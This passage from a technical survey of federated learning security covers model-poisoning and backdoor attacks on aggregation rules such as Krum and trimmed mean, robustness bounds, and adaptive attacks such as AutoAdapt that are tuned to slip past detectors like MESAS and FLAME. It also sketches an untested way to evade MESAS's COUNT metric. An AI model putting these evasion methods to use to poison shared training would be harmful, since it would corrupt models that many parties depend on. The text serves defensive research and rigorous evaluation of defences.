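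For 12 attackers among 51 clients, the formula gives a $z$ of only about 0.6, but these experiments used 1 and 1.5. They show that the attack works, though not that its malicious values stayed within the range calculated to be safe. Baruch and colleagues also tested only one version of trimmed mean, which keeps the values nearest the median rather than removing equal numbers from each end.

A smaller shift, $z = 0.2$, was enough to plant a backdoor. With 12 attackers, a bright square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image produced the attacker's label 95% of the time under Krum and 81% under trimmed mean, but only 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on clean images fell to 52.5% under Krum and 55.6% under trimmed mean. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) had already shown that one malicious client among ten could plant a backdoor under Krum, which chose that client's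 update in 26 of 40 rounds.

### Pushing against the direction of training

Baruch and colleagues used the same update against every rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead designed a separate attack for each. Let $s_j$ be 1 if parameter $j$ would rise in this round without an attack, and −1 if it would fall. The attacker chooses its updates to maximise

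$$s^{\top}(w - w') ,$$

where $w$ is the global model the server would compute without the attack and $w'$ is the one it computes with it. In other words, the attacker tries to move each parameter as far as possible against the direction of training.

To attack Krum, one malicious client sends the model $w_t - \lambda s$, where $w_t$ is the current global model. The other malicious clients send near-copies so that this model has close neighbours. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum, run in simulation, selects the malicious model.

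For trimmed mean, the attacker sends values just below the lowest honest value if the parameter would otherwise rise, and just above the highest if it would fall. Fang and colleagues prove that no other single-round attack does better on their objective. In the earlier example, the attacker sends 0.79, which lowers the result from the honest average of 1.07 to 1.00.

The main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with moderately uneven data. "Partial knowledge" in the table means that the attacker knows the aggregation rule but sees only its own clients' data and models. All figures are accuracy percentages.

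| Task | Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Krum | 86 | 87 | 28 | 20 |
| | Trimmed mean | 88 | 87 | 77 | 48 |
| Digits, neural network | Krum | 89 | 90 | 25 | 23 |
| | Trimmed mean | 94 | 93 | 86 | 77 |
| Tissue images, neural network | Krum | 71 | 57 | 27 | 19 |
| | Trimmed mean | 83 | 63 | 31 | 31 |

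On the digits, label flipping had almost no effect. The same 20 clients could reduce Krum's accuracy to about 20% with a different attack, so a test that used only label flipping would have made both rules appear to work. Hiding the honest updates from the attacker barely protected Krum. It helped trimmed mean more on the digits but did not help it on the tissue images.

### Fitting the attack to the rule and the data

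In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, generalised these attacks. Their malicious update has the form

$$x_{\text{mal}} = \bar{x} + \gamma p ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the honest updates, $p$ is a direction of harm and $\gamma$ is how far to go. Fang and colleagues had fixed the form of the harmful direction in advance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr choose $p$ to suit the dataset, and then look for the most effective $\gamma$ that the server's rule will accept.

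If the attacker doesn't know the rule, it can use one of two general limits on $\gamma$. The Min-Max attack keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert x_{\text{mal}} - x_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert .$$

The Min-Sum attack keeps the malicious update's total distance from all the honest updates no larger than the largest such total for any honest client's update. This usually keeps the malicious update closer to the rest. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists both attacks among the common ones that a new defence should face.

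In a large model, the Min-Max limit lets an attacker submit an update far from the honest average. If honest updates have independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, they lie about $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma$ apart, but only about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ from their average. By Pythagoras's theorem, an attacker can move about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ from that average in one chosen direction before breaking the limit. With a million parameters, this is 1,000 times the noise in any single parameter.

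Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones did. Such a ratio can be very large when the earlier attack did almost nothing, so the upper figure reflects the weakness of the earlier attacks as much as the strength of theirs. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) compares the attacks with 20% of clients malicious. The versions designed for a particular rule did more damage than those of Fang and colleagues in every setting. Min-Max and Min-Sum beat the attack by Baruch and colleagues in most settings, which Shejwalkar attributes to the very small changes that the Baruch attack makes.

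They also proposed a defence, divide-and-conquer. According to the thesis, it stopped all these attacks on identically distributed data. On handwriting data divided by writer, it failed against an attacker who could see the honest updates but succeeded against one who could not.

### Why the attacks do not refute the proofs

The theorems remain true. Fang and colleagues say that the error bounds for trimmed mean and median still hold under their attacks. Those bounds describe how the error changes as the numbers of clients and examples grow. They ignore constant factors, so they would be the same if every error were 100 times larger.

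Later work made the guarantee for a single round more precise. A rule $R$ is "$(f,\kappa)$-robust" if, whatever the $f$ attackers send,

$$\lVert R(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the squared error, and the right side is the variance of the honest updates times a constant $\kappa$, the robustness coefficient. The guarantee therefore limits the error relative to the spread of the honest updates, and the attacks work within that spread.

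*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a version of Krum with one more neighbour in each score has $\kappa = 6(1 + f/(n-2f))$, which is 7.2 for the seven clients in the example. The honest updates there have a variance of 0.039, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.53. Any result from 0.54 to 1.60 would satisfy it, although the honest updates range only from 0.8 to 1.4. Moving the result to 0.9 produces an error of 0.17, so the guarantee still holds.

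The parameter still rises despite an error of that size, but late in training the same error can reverse its direction. If we subtract 1 from every number in the example, the honest clients send −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the attacker sends −0.15. The honest average is now 0.07, but Krum picks −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The spread is the same as before, but the honest clients agree much less on a direction, so they no longer outweigh the attack.

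*Fall of Empires* (2019) exploits this situation. Its attackers send a small multiple of the honest average with the sign reversed. If the gradient is small compared with the noise, this update lies near the middle of the honest ones, so Krum selects it and the model takes a small step backwards. The paper notes that Krum's proof assumes the noise is small relative to the gradient, so its guarantee does not apply here.

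These errors can also accumulate, because the guarantee applies to each round separately. An attacker who pushes the model in the same direction for hundreds of rounds can move it a long way without violating the guarantee in any of them. Fang and colleagues rely on this accumulation, but their target direction depends on the current round and may change. *PoisonedFL* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of earlier attacks, which coordinate malicious clients within a round but not across rounds.

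The experiments did not always satisfy the theorems' assumptions either. Fang and colleagues used data distributed unevenly across clients, which the theorem for trimmed mean excludes, so even their logistic regression results do not test it directly. The results of Baruch and colleagues are better evidence in this respect because their clients' data were identically distributed.

### The limit with uneven data

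If all clients draw from the same distribution, their updates become more alike as each client uses more examples, which leaves less room for an attack. With heterogeneous data, the clients' correct updates differ, so the spread between updates has a minimum, usually written $G^2$, that more data cannot reduce.

No rule can avoid the resulting error. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the lower bound

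$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

for every robust aggregation rule. A simple case explains it. Suppose that 80 of 100 clients send 0 and 20 send 1, and the server knows that 20 are malicious. If the attackers are the 20 who sent 1, all the honest clients agree on 0, and a robust rule must return 0. But the attackers might instead be among those who sent 0, in which case the 20 clients who sent 1 are honest and the correct average is 20/80, or 0.25.

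The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must return 0 in both. In the second case the squared error is 0.0625 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so their ratio is one third, which is exactly $f/(n-2f)$. The 20 honest clients might be hospitals with unusual patients, and a rule that protects the model from 20 attackers would have to ignore these hospitals' updates too.

This lower bound applies to any method that uses updates from only one round. It helps explain why, in the clothing experiment by Khan and colleagues, more uneven data hurt trimmed mean mainly under attack.

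### Attempts to reduce the spread

Baruch and colleagues noted that the defences of the time treated each round separately. One response is momentum, where each client sends a running average of its updates, $v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + (1-\mu)x_t$, instead of the latest one. If the noise is independent between rounds, $\mu = 0.9$ reduces its standard deviation to about 23% of the original, which leaves an attacker much less noise to hide in. But momentum cannot average away differences between clients' data, because those persist from round to round.

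The server can use history too. Centred clipping starts from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

This is norm bounding with the centre moved from zero to $v$. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove that it is $(f,\kappa)$-robust for any minority of attackers. But a distant update still contributes a deviation of length $\tau$, so attackers whose updates all deviate in the same direction bias the result. The bias grows as the data become more uneven and the share of attackers rises, and it compounds over rounds. Wang and colleagues' replacement gives no weight to any update further away than $\tau$.

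Other methods make the updates more alike before the server applies Krum or another rule. In bucketing, the server randomly groups the updates, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. Averaging independent updates in pairs halves their variance. But a single attacker contaminates its whole group, so with pairs, a rule that tolerates just under half of its inputs being malicious may tolerate just under a quarter of the clients being malicious. Shejwalkar found that resampling, a related method, made existing defences significantly less robust to the newer attacks because more of the inputs contained malicious updates.

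*Fixing by Mixing* introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the original example with an attacker at 0.85, the update 0.9 becomes 0.975, the average of every update except 1.4. Krum then returns 0.975 instead of 0.9, which almost halves the error.

Wang and colleagues cite a proof that mixing improves a rule's robustness when the fraction of attackers is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$. That expression never exceeds one ninth, and for Krum it is about 10%. Mixing may help beyond that point, but the proof does not cover a fraction of 20%, which most of these experiments use.

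### MultiKrum and the best possible coefficient

Krum applies only one update, so it discards most of the honest clients' work. MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 6$ in the example, it returns the honest average, 1.07, when the attacker sends −10, and 0.975 when the attacker sends 0.85.

Bareilles and colleagues list many papers in which practitioners preferred MultiKrum, but for years nobody had proved that it was robust. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version, which selects one update, removes it and runs Krum again. They left open whether the version defined above, which calculates the scores only once, is also robust. Bareilles and colleagues proved its robustness in 2026.

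They also identified a weakness in how researchers used $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. A rule that satisfies the definition with $\kappa = 3$ also satisfies it with $\kappa = 8$, so a published coefficient may reflect a loose proof rather than a weak rule. They define a single value for each rule $F$:

$$\kappa^\star(F) = \sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\,S} \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2} .$$

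The supremum covers all possible updates and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients who might be the honest ones. It is therefore the largest error, relative to the honest spread, that a full-information attacker could cause in one round.

The proof for MultiKrum uses two facts. First, the selected updates have the lowest scores, so their average score cannot exceed the honest clients' average, which is at most twice the honest variance. Second, any update's $n-f$ nearest neighbours include at least $n-2f$ honest updates, so an update with a low score must lie near honest ones. At most $f$ of the $m$ updates that MultiKrum averages can be malicious, which further limits their effect on the average.

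The exact values of $\kappa^\star$ for these rules are still unknown, but the formulas give ranges. The table shows these ranges for 100 clients, with $m = n-f$ for MultiKrum. The upper limit for trimmed mean comes from the coefficient that Wang and colleagues list, and its lower limit is the one that applies to every rule.

| Rule | 10 attackers | 20 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.13 | 0.33 |
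| Trimmed mean | 0.13 to 0.84 | 0.33 to 2.67 |
| MultiKrum | 0.50 to 2.62 | 1.33 to 4.43 |
| Krum | 1.20 to 6.56 | 1.58 to 7.77 |

With ten attackers, trimmed mean has a better worst case than Krum, because its highest possible coefficient is below Krum's lowest. This agrees with the experiments, in which Krum usually lost the most accuracy. The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so these bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust than Krum. MultiKrum's upper bound is also loose, because with no attackers and $m = n$, MultiKrum is the average and makes no error, but the formula still gives 1.

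Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficient of trimmed mean as an open problem. Even an exact value would apply to only one round. The accuracy lost over a training run would depend on whether the errors the attacker causes cancel or add up across rounds.

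## MESAS and AutoAdapt: what counts as an adaptive attacker

Krum and trimmed mean did much worse against attacks designed for them than against label flipping. Researchers who propose a new defence now usually test it against a tailored attack themselves and call the attacker "adaptive". Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, object that the word means different things in different papers, which makes the reported detection results hard to interpret or compare.

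### A penalty for looking unusual

The most common definition comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suppose that the server rejects updates that look anomalous and that the attacker knows how it decides. The attacker trains a backdoored model to minimise

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}} .$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the error on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples, so a low value means the model works normally and also contains the backdoor. $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server, such as by its distance from the global model or one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. After training, the attacker scales up the update, so the method is called constrain-and-scale.

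The attacker chooses $\alpha$ by hand, and whether the attack succeeds can depend on that choice. Suppose a model has one parameter $x$, the backdoor's error is $(x-1)^2$ and the penalty is $x^2$. The weighted loss is lowest at $x = \alpha$. If the backdoor works when $x$ is at least 0.22 and the server rejects anything above 0.28, every $\alpha$ from 0.22 to 0.28 defeats the defence. A researcher who tries only 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 will miss this range and may report that the defence withstands adaptive attacks. The right $\alpha$ also depends on the penalty's scale. If the penalty is $0.01x^2$ instead, $\alpha = 0.25$ gives $x = 0.97$, which the server rejects.

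*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) shows how much this matters in practice. It tests an attack of this type on CIFAR-10 with three values of the attack's weight, $\beta$. FLAME, one of the defences, groups updates by direction, discards the outlying group, shortens the remaining updates and adds noise. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Server's method | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
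|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7 | 83.4 | 3.8 |
| FLAME | 94.1 | 28.2 | 3.8 |
| MultiKrum | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

As $\beta$ fell, FLAME accepted more of the malicious updates (from 66% to 85%), but those updates contained less of the backdoor. At $\beta = 0.001$ the attack failed even against a plain average, so someone who tested only that setting would wrongly credit FLAME with stopping it. MultiKrum rejected every malicious update at all three settings, but a different attack, which poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor, succeeded against it 95% of the time.

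### One word, several attackers

Other papers use "adaptive" for different kinds of attacker. In the norm-bounding test by Sun and colleagues, the attacker trained under a hard limit on the length of its update instead of a penalty. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing defences, offers "adaptive" versions of the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*, which adjust the size of the malicious change but keep its general form. Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, write that some papers, including the one that introduced FLAME, do not define the adaptive attacker's capabilities.

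Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, write the loss behind most backdoor attacks as

$$\text{error on clean data} + \lambda \cdot \text{error on triggered data} + \alpha\,\lVert \theta - \theta_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ is the malicious model and $\theta_t$ the global one. A larger $\alpha$ here makes the attack stealthier, whereas in constrain-and-scale it makes the attack less stealthy. The penalty is also the same whatever the server does, so an attacker could use this loss without knowing the defence.

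Fang and Chen's own attack falls between a fixed attack and a tailored one. It reverses the signs of the roughly 1% of weights that matter least to the ordinary task, and optimises the trigger along with the model. The attacker can choose between two ways of ranking the weights, depending on the defence. Fang and Chen ran this attack against seven defences, which makes the results easy to compare but may miss a weakness that only one of the seven has.

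### A stronger attacker

Krauß and Dmitrienko noticed a further problem for the attacker when a defence measures several properties of an update. The attacker needs a penalty for each property, and the penalties may differ greatly in size. If the main loss is 10 and two penalties are 1 and 0.0001, training will practically ignore the smaller penalty, even if it measures the property that exposes the attack.

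Their "strong adaptive adversary" first multiplies each penalty by a factor that brings it up to the size of the largest loss:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \dots).$$

In the example, $\lambda_1$ is 10 and $\lambda_2$ is 100,000. The attacker calculates these factors once, at the start. It can also edit the model directly, for instance by replacing its last layer with one from an honestly trained model. It knows the server's code, including the defence, and controls just under half of the clients.

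They designed a defence, MESAS, to withstand this attacker. The server calculates six metrics for each client's model, both for the whole model and for each layer:

- the Euclidean distance from the global model
- the cosine distance from the global model
- the number of parameters that increased (COUNT)
- the variance of the parameters (VAR)
- the largest change to any parameter (MAX)
- the smallest change that is not zero (MIN)

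Krauß and Dmitrienko chose metrics that are linked, so that evading one would expose the attacker in another. An attacker who shortens an update to reduce the Euclidean distance also changes the cosine distance, and one who corrects the variance with a few extreme values changes MAX.

For each metric, the server takes the median as a typical honest value and compares the clients above it with those below. Suppose five clients have distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.0. The two values below the median of 1.2 differ from it by 0.15 on average, and the two above it by 0.75. MESAS checks for this kind of lopsidedness with three statistical tests, which compare the means, variances and overall distributions of the gaps on each side of the median. It also looks for any value more than three standard deviations from the mean.

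If a test is significant, the server divides the clients into two clusters and marks the smaller one (here, the clients at 1.9 and 2.0) as malicious. After checking every metric, it removes the marked clients and repeats the process with the rest until no test is significant. The method assumes that most clients are honest. It also depends on how strict the tests are, and Krauß and Dmitrienko acknowledge that new tasks may need different significance levels.

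### How well MESAS detected attacks

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, nine of them malicious, with a coloured mark as the trigger. They started from a global model that had already had 50 rounds of honest training. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, after the server combined the updates. Of the defences not yet described, FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose last-layer updates are suspiciously similar, and FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset.

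| Defence | Basic backdoor | More poisoned data, honest last layer | Distance matched to honest models | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 64 | 84 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 44 | 65 | 86 | 76 |
| MultiKrum | 83 | 94 | 96 | 90 |
| FLAME | 79 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| FoolsGold | 2 | 64 | 2 | 76 |
| FLTrust | 23 | 46 | 75 | 82 |
| MESAS | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

FoolsGold stopped the distance-matching attack completely but failed once the attacker supplied an honest last layer. FLTrust was weaker against distance matching. If a test used only one of these attacks, its ranking of the two defences would therefore depend on which one it used. The comparison is also a hard test for MultiKrum, because it falls just outside the range that Krum's proof covers. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of attackers and $n$ the number of clients, but with nine attackers among 20 clients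 both sides equal 20.

MESAS kept the attack success rate at about 2% throughout, which is what honest updates alone would give in most of these settings. It also classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly in three untargeted attacks. But a defence can keep the attack success rate low while rejecting many honest clients. Against a "clean-label" backdoor, which adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, Krauß and Dmitrienko report a "false negative rate" of 81%. Their other figures show that this term means the share of honest clients rejected, so MESAS rejected nine of the eleven. They attribute this to an unlucky combination of one unusual honest client and the maximum number of attackers, and could not reproduce it deliberately.

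They then tried to evade MESAS. With the rescaled penalties they matched honest values for MIN, MAX and both distances, but MESAS still detected the attack through VAR and COUNT. In a few experiments they also matched VAR, but accuracy fell severely. They never matched COUNT. It depends only on whether each parameter went up or down, so a tiny change to the model usually leaves it the same. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives ordinary training no indication of how to change the parameters to improve it.

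The MESAS paper concludes that its defence is robust against strong adaptive attackers. Its experiments support only the narrower claim that the defence withstood the particular methods used to combine the penalties. The paper also tested adding the penalties without rescaling them, rescaling them in other ways, and using a general algorithm for balancing several objectives, which produced broken models.

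### AutoAdapt: constraints instead of a weight

Krauß and Dmitrienko returned to the problem with two colleagues. An attacker doesn't need a model that looks as normal as possible, only one that looks normal enough for the server to accept it. AutoAdapt, the method that Krauß and colleagues developed, therefore treats the attack as constrained optimisation:

$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_j(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } j .$$

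Here $x$ stands for the model's parameters and $f$ for the error on ordinary and triggered examples. The attacker first trains honest models on the clients it controls and records the lowest and highest values of each metric. If the honest models' cosine distances range from $c_{\min}$ to $c_{\max}$, the malicious model's distance $c(x)$ must satisfy $c_{\min} - c(x) \le 0$ and $c(x) - c_{\max} \le 0$.

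AutoAdapt enforces these constraints with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that adds penalties and adjusts them as it goes:

$$L = f(x) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_j \Big(\max\big(0,\ \mu_j + \rho\, h_j(x)\big)^2 - \mu_j^2\Big).$$

Each multiplier $\mu_j$ starts at zero. While the model violates constraint $j$, $\mu_j$ grows by $\rho\, h_j(x)$ after every step, so the pressure to satisfy that constraint increases. Once the model satisfies it, $\mu_j$ returns to zero and training concentrates on the backdoor. AutoAdapt sets $\rho$ automatically, and the exact value of $\rho$ matters little.

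In the one-parameter example, the attacker minimises $(x-1)^2$ subject to $x \le 0.28$. With $\rho = 10$, the successive solutions are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.283, approaching 0.28. The backdoor works at 0.28, and the attacker reaches that point without searching for $\alpha$. Because these solutions all lie above the limit, Krauß and colleagues suggest aiming for a range slightly narrower than the real one.

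Their experiments again used CIFAR-10 and nine malicious clients among 20, but the backdoor made the model label green cars as birds. Clients trained for ten epochs (passes through their data), and the constraints applied from the eighth. Matching the cosine distance of the whole model took four to seven batches. The hardest test constrained both cosine and Euclidean distance in seven groups of layers, for a total of 28 constraints. After two to four epochs, the model satisfied 26 and very nearly satisfied the other two. Constrain-and-scale handled the simpler cases once they had found a good $\alpha$, but when they tried to match every layer, at least one always looked abnormal.

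The reported 15-fold speedup of AutoAdapt compares it with nine runs of the older method, each using a different value of the weight $\alpha$. Those nine runs took 229 seconds in total, while AutoAdapt took 15 seconds with one constrained epoch or 21 with three. A single run of the older method took 25 seconds, so most of the saving comes from not having to search for $\alpha$.

Krauß and colleagues ran AutoAdapt against four defences:

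- A simple clustering defence separated malicious from honest models before adaptation. Afterwards it rejected only one honest client, and the backdoor worked 100% of the time.
- FoolsGold accepted the malicious updates once their last layer matched the honest range.
- Krum and MultiKrum selected only malicious models, again with 100% backdoor success.

The results for Krum and MultiKrum add little, because a backdoor of the same kind had already reached 80% and 100% against them in the MESAS experiments without any adaptation. Krauß and colleagues did not run AutoAdapt against MESAS, although MESAS is the obvious target for a method that handles many metrics at once. AutoAdapt could not have attacked all six MESAS metrics directly, because it needs a usable gradient for each constraint and COUNT does not provide one. Krauß and colleagues acknowledge that writing a suitable loss for a defence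 can be very difficult.

### Finding the weakest step

Researchers studying adversarial examples ran into this difficulty earlier. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with a small change that makes a trained model misclassify it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences published at leading conferences. Nearly all of the defence papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defences with techniques that were already well known.

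One of these defences checked that adding noise to an input did not change the model's answer, and that the input was not too far from the boundary between two classes. Its creators tested it with an attack that tried to minimise the sum of four losses. Tramèr and colleagues thought this attack was unlikely to reduce all four at once. They instead made an adversarial example that passed the noise check, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

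They recommend finding the one or two components a defence depends on and attacking those as simply as possible. The loss should also be "consistent", meaning that a better value always makes a successful attack more likely. An attack on another of the defences tried to fool the detectors for every wrong class, although it needed to fool only one. Targeting one class at a time reduced the defended model's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

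Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found a similar problem in models that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. They surveyed 49 defences, almost none of which had been tested against an adaptive attack, and designed adaptive attacks for seven. Measured robustness was on average 40% lower under these attacks than under standard ones, and almost half of the defences did worse than a model with no defence.

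One of the seven, SVD-GCN, simplifies the network mathematically before the model uses it. This removes many of an attacker's changes and makes the gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the simplification with an approximation with better gradients, used it to design their changes to the network, and tested them on the unaltered defence. Accuracy fell to 24% when they altered the network before training and to 9% when they altered it afterwards.

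An attacker could treat COUNT in the same way, by training with a smooth approximation of it, or could adjust it after training. Reversing the smallest parameter changes would alter COUNT but leave the Euclidean distance, MIN and MAX unchanged, and would probably do little harm to the backdoor. Neither method is certain to defeat MESAS, but both target the metric that stopped the attack. The attempts that Krauß and Dmitrienko describe mostly varied how to balance up to seven losses, a kind of attack that Tramèr and colleagues found unreliable.

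### Automating the search

Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic tool could test defences comprehensively. AutoAttack, the best one available at the time, had covered four of the 13 defences they studied, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

Recent work on federated learning automates some of the adjustment. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) uses clues from the server's aggregation to rebalance the harmful and camouflaging parts of the loss during the attack, which is roughly what a researcher does when searching for $\alpha$. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 47.07% in tests against nine defences on two datasets. *POLAR* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide a backdoor attack layer by layer, and notes that earlier such attacks needed too much computing to be practical. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented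 Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) extends learned attacks to the federated training of language models and targets defences based on distance and similarity.

These methods adjust an attack whose general form a person has chosen, so someone still has to identify the weak step. That may also change. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though mostly by improving known ideas.

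### Stating the attacker's knowledge and effort

Because "adaptive" covers so many attackers, a paper should specify what its attacker knows.

| The attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | Use a standard attack with its usual settings |
| The method but not its settings | Design an attack for that method and estimate the settings |
| The method and its settings | Also run the defence in advance, using its own clients' honest updates to estimate everyone else's |
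| All of this and every honest update | Calculate the server's response before sending anything (the full-information attacker) |

Keeping the settings secret may not help much. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe how an attacker could find a hidden length limit by sending longer and longer updates from one client until the server bans it. The attacker could also train several honest models and assume the limit lies near the longest of their updates, since the server must avoid rejecting many honest clients.

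A test can be weak even when the attacker knows everything about the model. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences whose designers had all claimed they would withstand such attackers. The original tests missed the weaknesses because the attacks were poor. A paper should therefore also report which losses and weights its authors tried, how long they spent and which attempts failed.

A successful attack shows that a defence is weak under the stated threat model, however little work the attack took, but a failed attack shows only that this attempt did not work. An evaluator with limited time can learn more from a failure by first running the attack with no defence, which would have exposed the problem with $\beta = 0.001$. Switching off one component of the defence at a time may show which one stopped the attack, and the remaining time is best spent on that component. If more computing and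 new random starts barely change the result, poor optimisation is less likely to explain the failure, though the attack may still have the wrong objective.

Even then, the evaluator has only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack could lower the estimate. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on one of their seven defences, but three days for SVD-GCN. SVD-GCN turned out to be the weakest of the seven, yet an evaluator who had stopped after two days would have recorded the attack on it as a failure.

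## Hammer and Anvil: defences tested against an attacker who sees everything

A weak defence can survive an adaptive attack because the attacker has to guess something, such as the server's settings or the honest clients' updates. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues (2025) removed this guesswork by testing defences against an attacker with full information. With at most two malicious clients among 20, this attacker planted a backdoor despite four of the five defences discussed below. They then added a second stage, fine-tuning on clean data, to six defences. Three of these combinations kept the attack success rate below 50% even with eight malicious clients.

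### Why assume that the attacker knows everything

The assumption comes from cryptography, where designers suppose that an opponent knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. A cipher that is safe only while its method stays secret becomes useless once someone leaks the method or works it out. Most aggregation rules have no equivalent of a key. Researchers publish the rules, and an attacker can estimate the rest from its own clients. A defence that relies on those estimates being poor may fail when they improve.

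An attacker with full information can also simulate the server and adjust its update until the simulation gives the result it wants. Only the server's later random choices, such as added noise, remain unpredictable.

### Large and small deviations

Fenaux and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by $\delta$, the expected distance between a malicious update and the honest ones. The "anvil" defences, outlier detection and robust aggregation, work when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious update then stands out. The "hammer" removes a backdoor afterwards, usually by training the model further on clean data. It should work best when $\delta$ is small, because a small change leaves less for the clean data to overwrite.

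Suppose a robust rule stops every backdoor with $\delta$ above 5, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below 3. If the server uses both, an attacker can still use any $\delta$ from 3 to 5. The combination is safe only if the two ranges meet, for example if fine-tuning removes everything up to 6. Pairing the robust rule with a second outlier detector instead of fine-tuning might lower the limit from 5 to 4.5, but it would not stop smaller deviations.

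*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for oilfield companies, independently found a similar pattern. Its filter missed ordinary backdoor updates because they were small and pointed in nearly the same direction as the server's reference, so the backdoor worked 100% of the time. Shortening the updates did not help against this backdoor, but it reduced the success rate to 5% when the attacker had tripled the update's length. Shortening the updates and adding noise reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate to 15%, but made the detector perform slightly worse.

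### FLAME and Multi-Metrics

The idea of using different tools for large and small deviations predates *Hammer and Anvil*. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) argued in *FLAME* that the only backdoors left after filtering are close to the honest updates, so removing them takes less noise. FLAME's clustering step keeps a group containing more than half of the clients. The server uses the median length of the updates to set both how far it shortens them and how much noise it adds.

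In a test on network traffic with 40 malicious clients among 100, noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which left accuracy at 54%. After clustering and shortening, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 100%. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the right amount of noise removes backdoors from linear models, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

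The FLAME paper assumes an attacker who knows how the server works, and it includes adaptive tests. In one, 80 of 200 clients each poisoned a random share of their data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated malicious models from honest ones. Clustering alone caught none of them and the backdoor always worked, but the complete defence reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0%. However, this attacker chose the amount of poisoned data at random and did not search for the strongest update that FLAME would accept.

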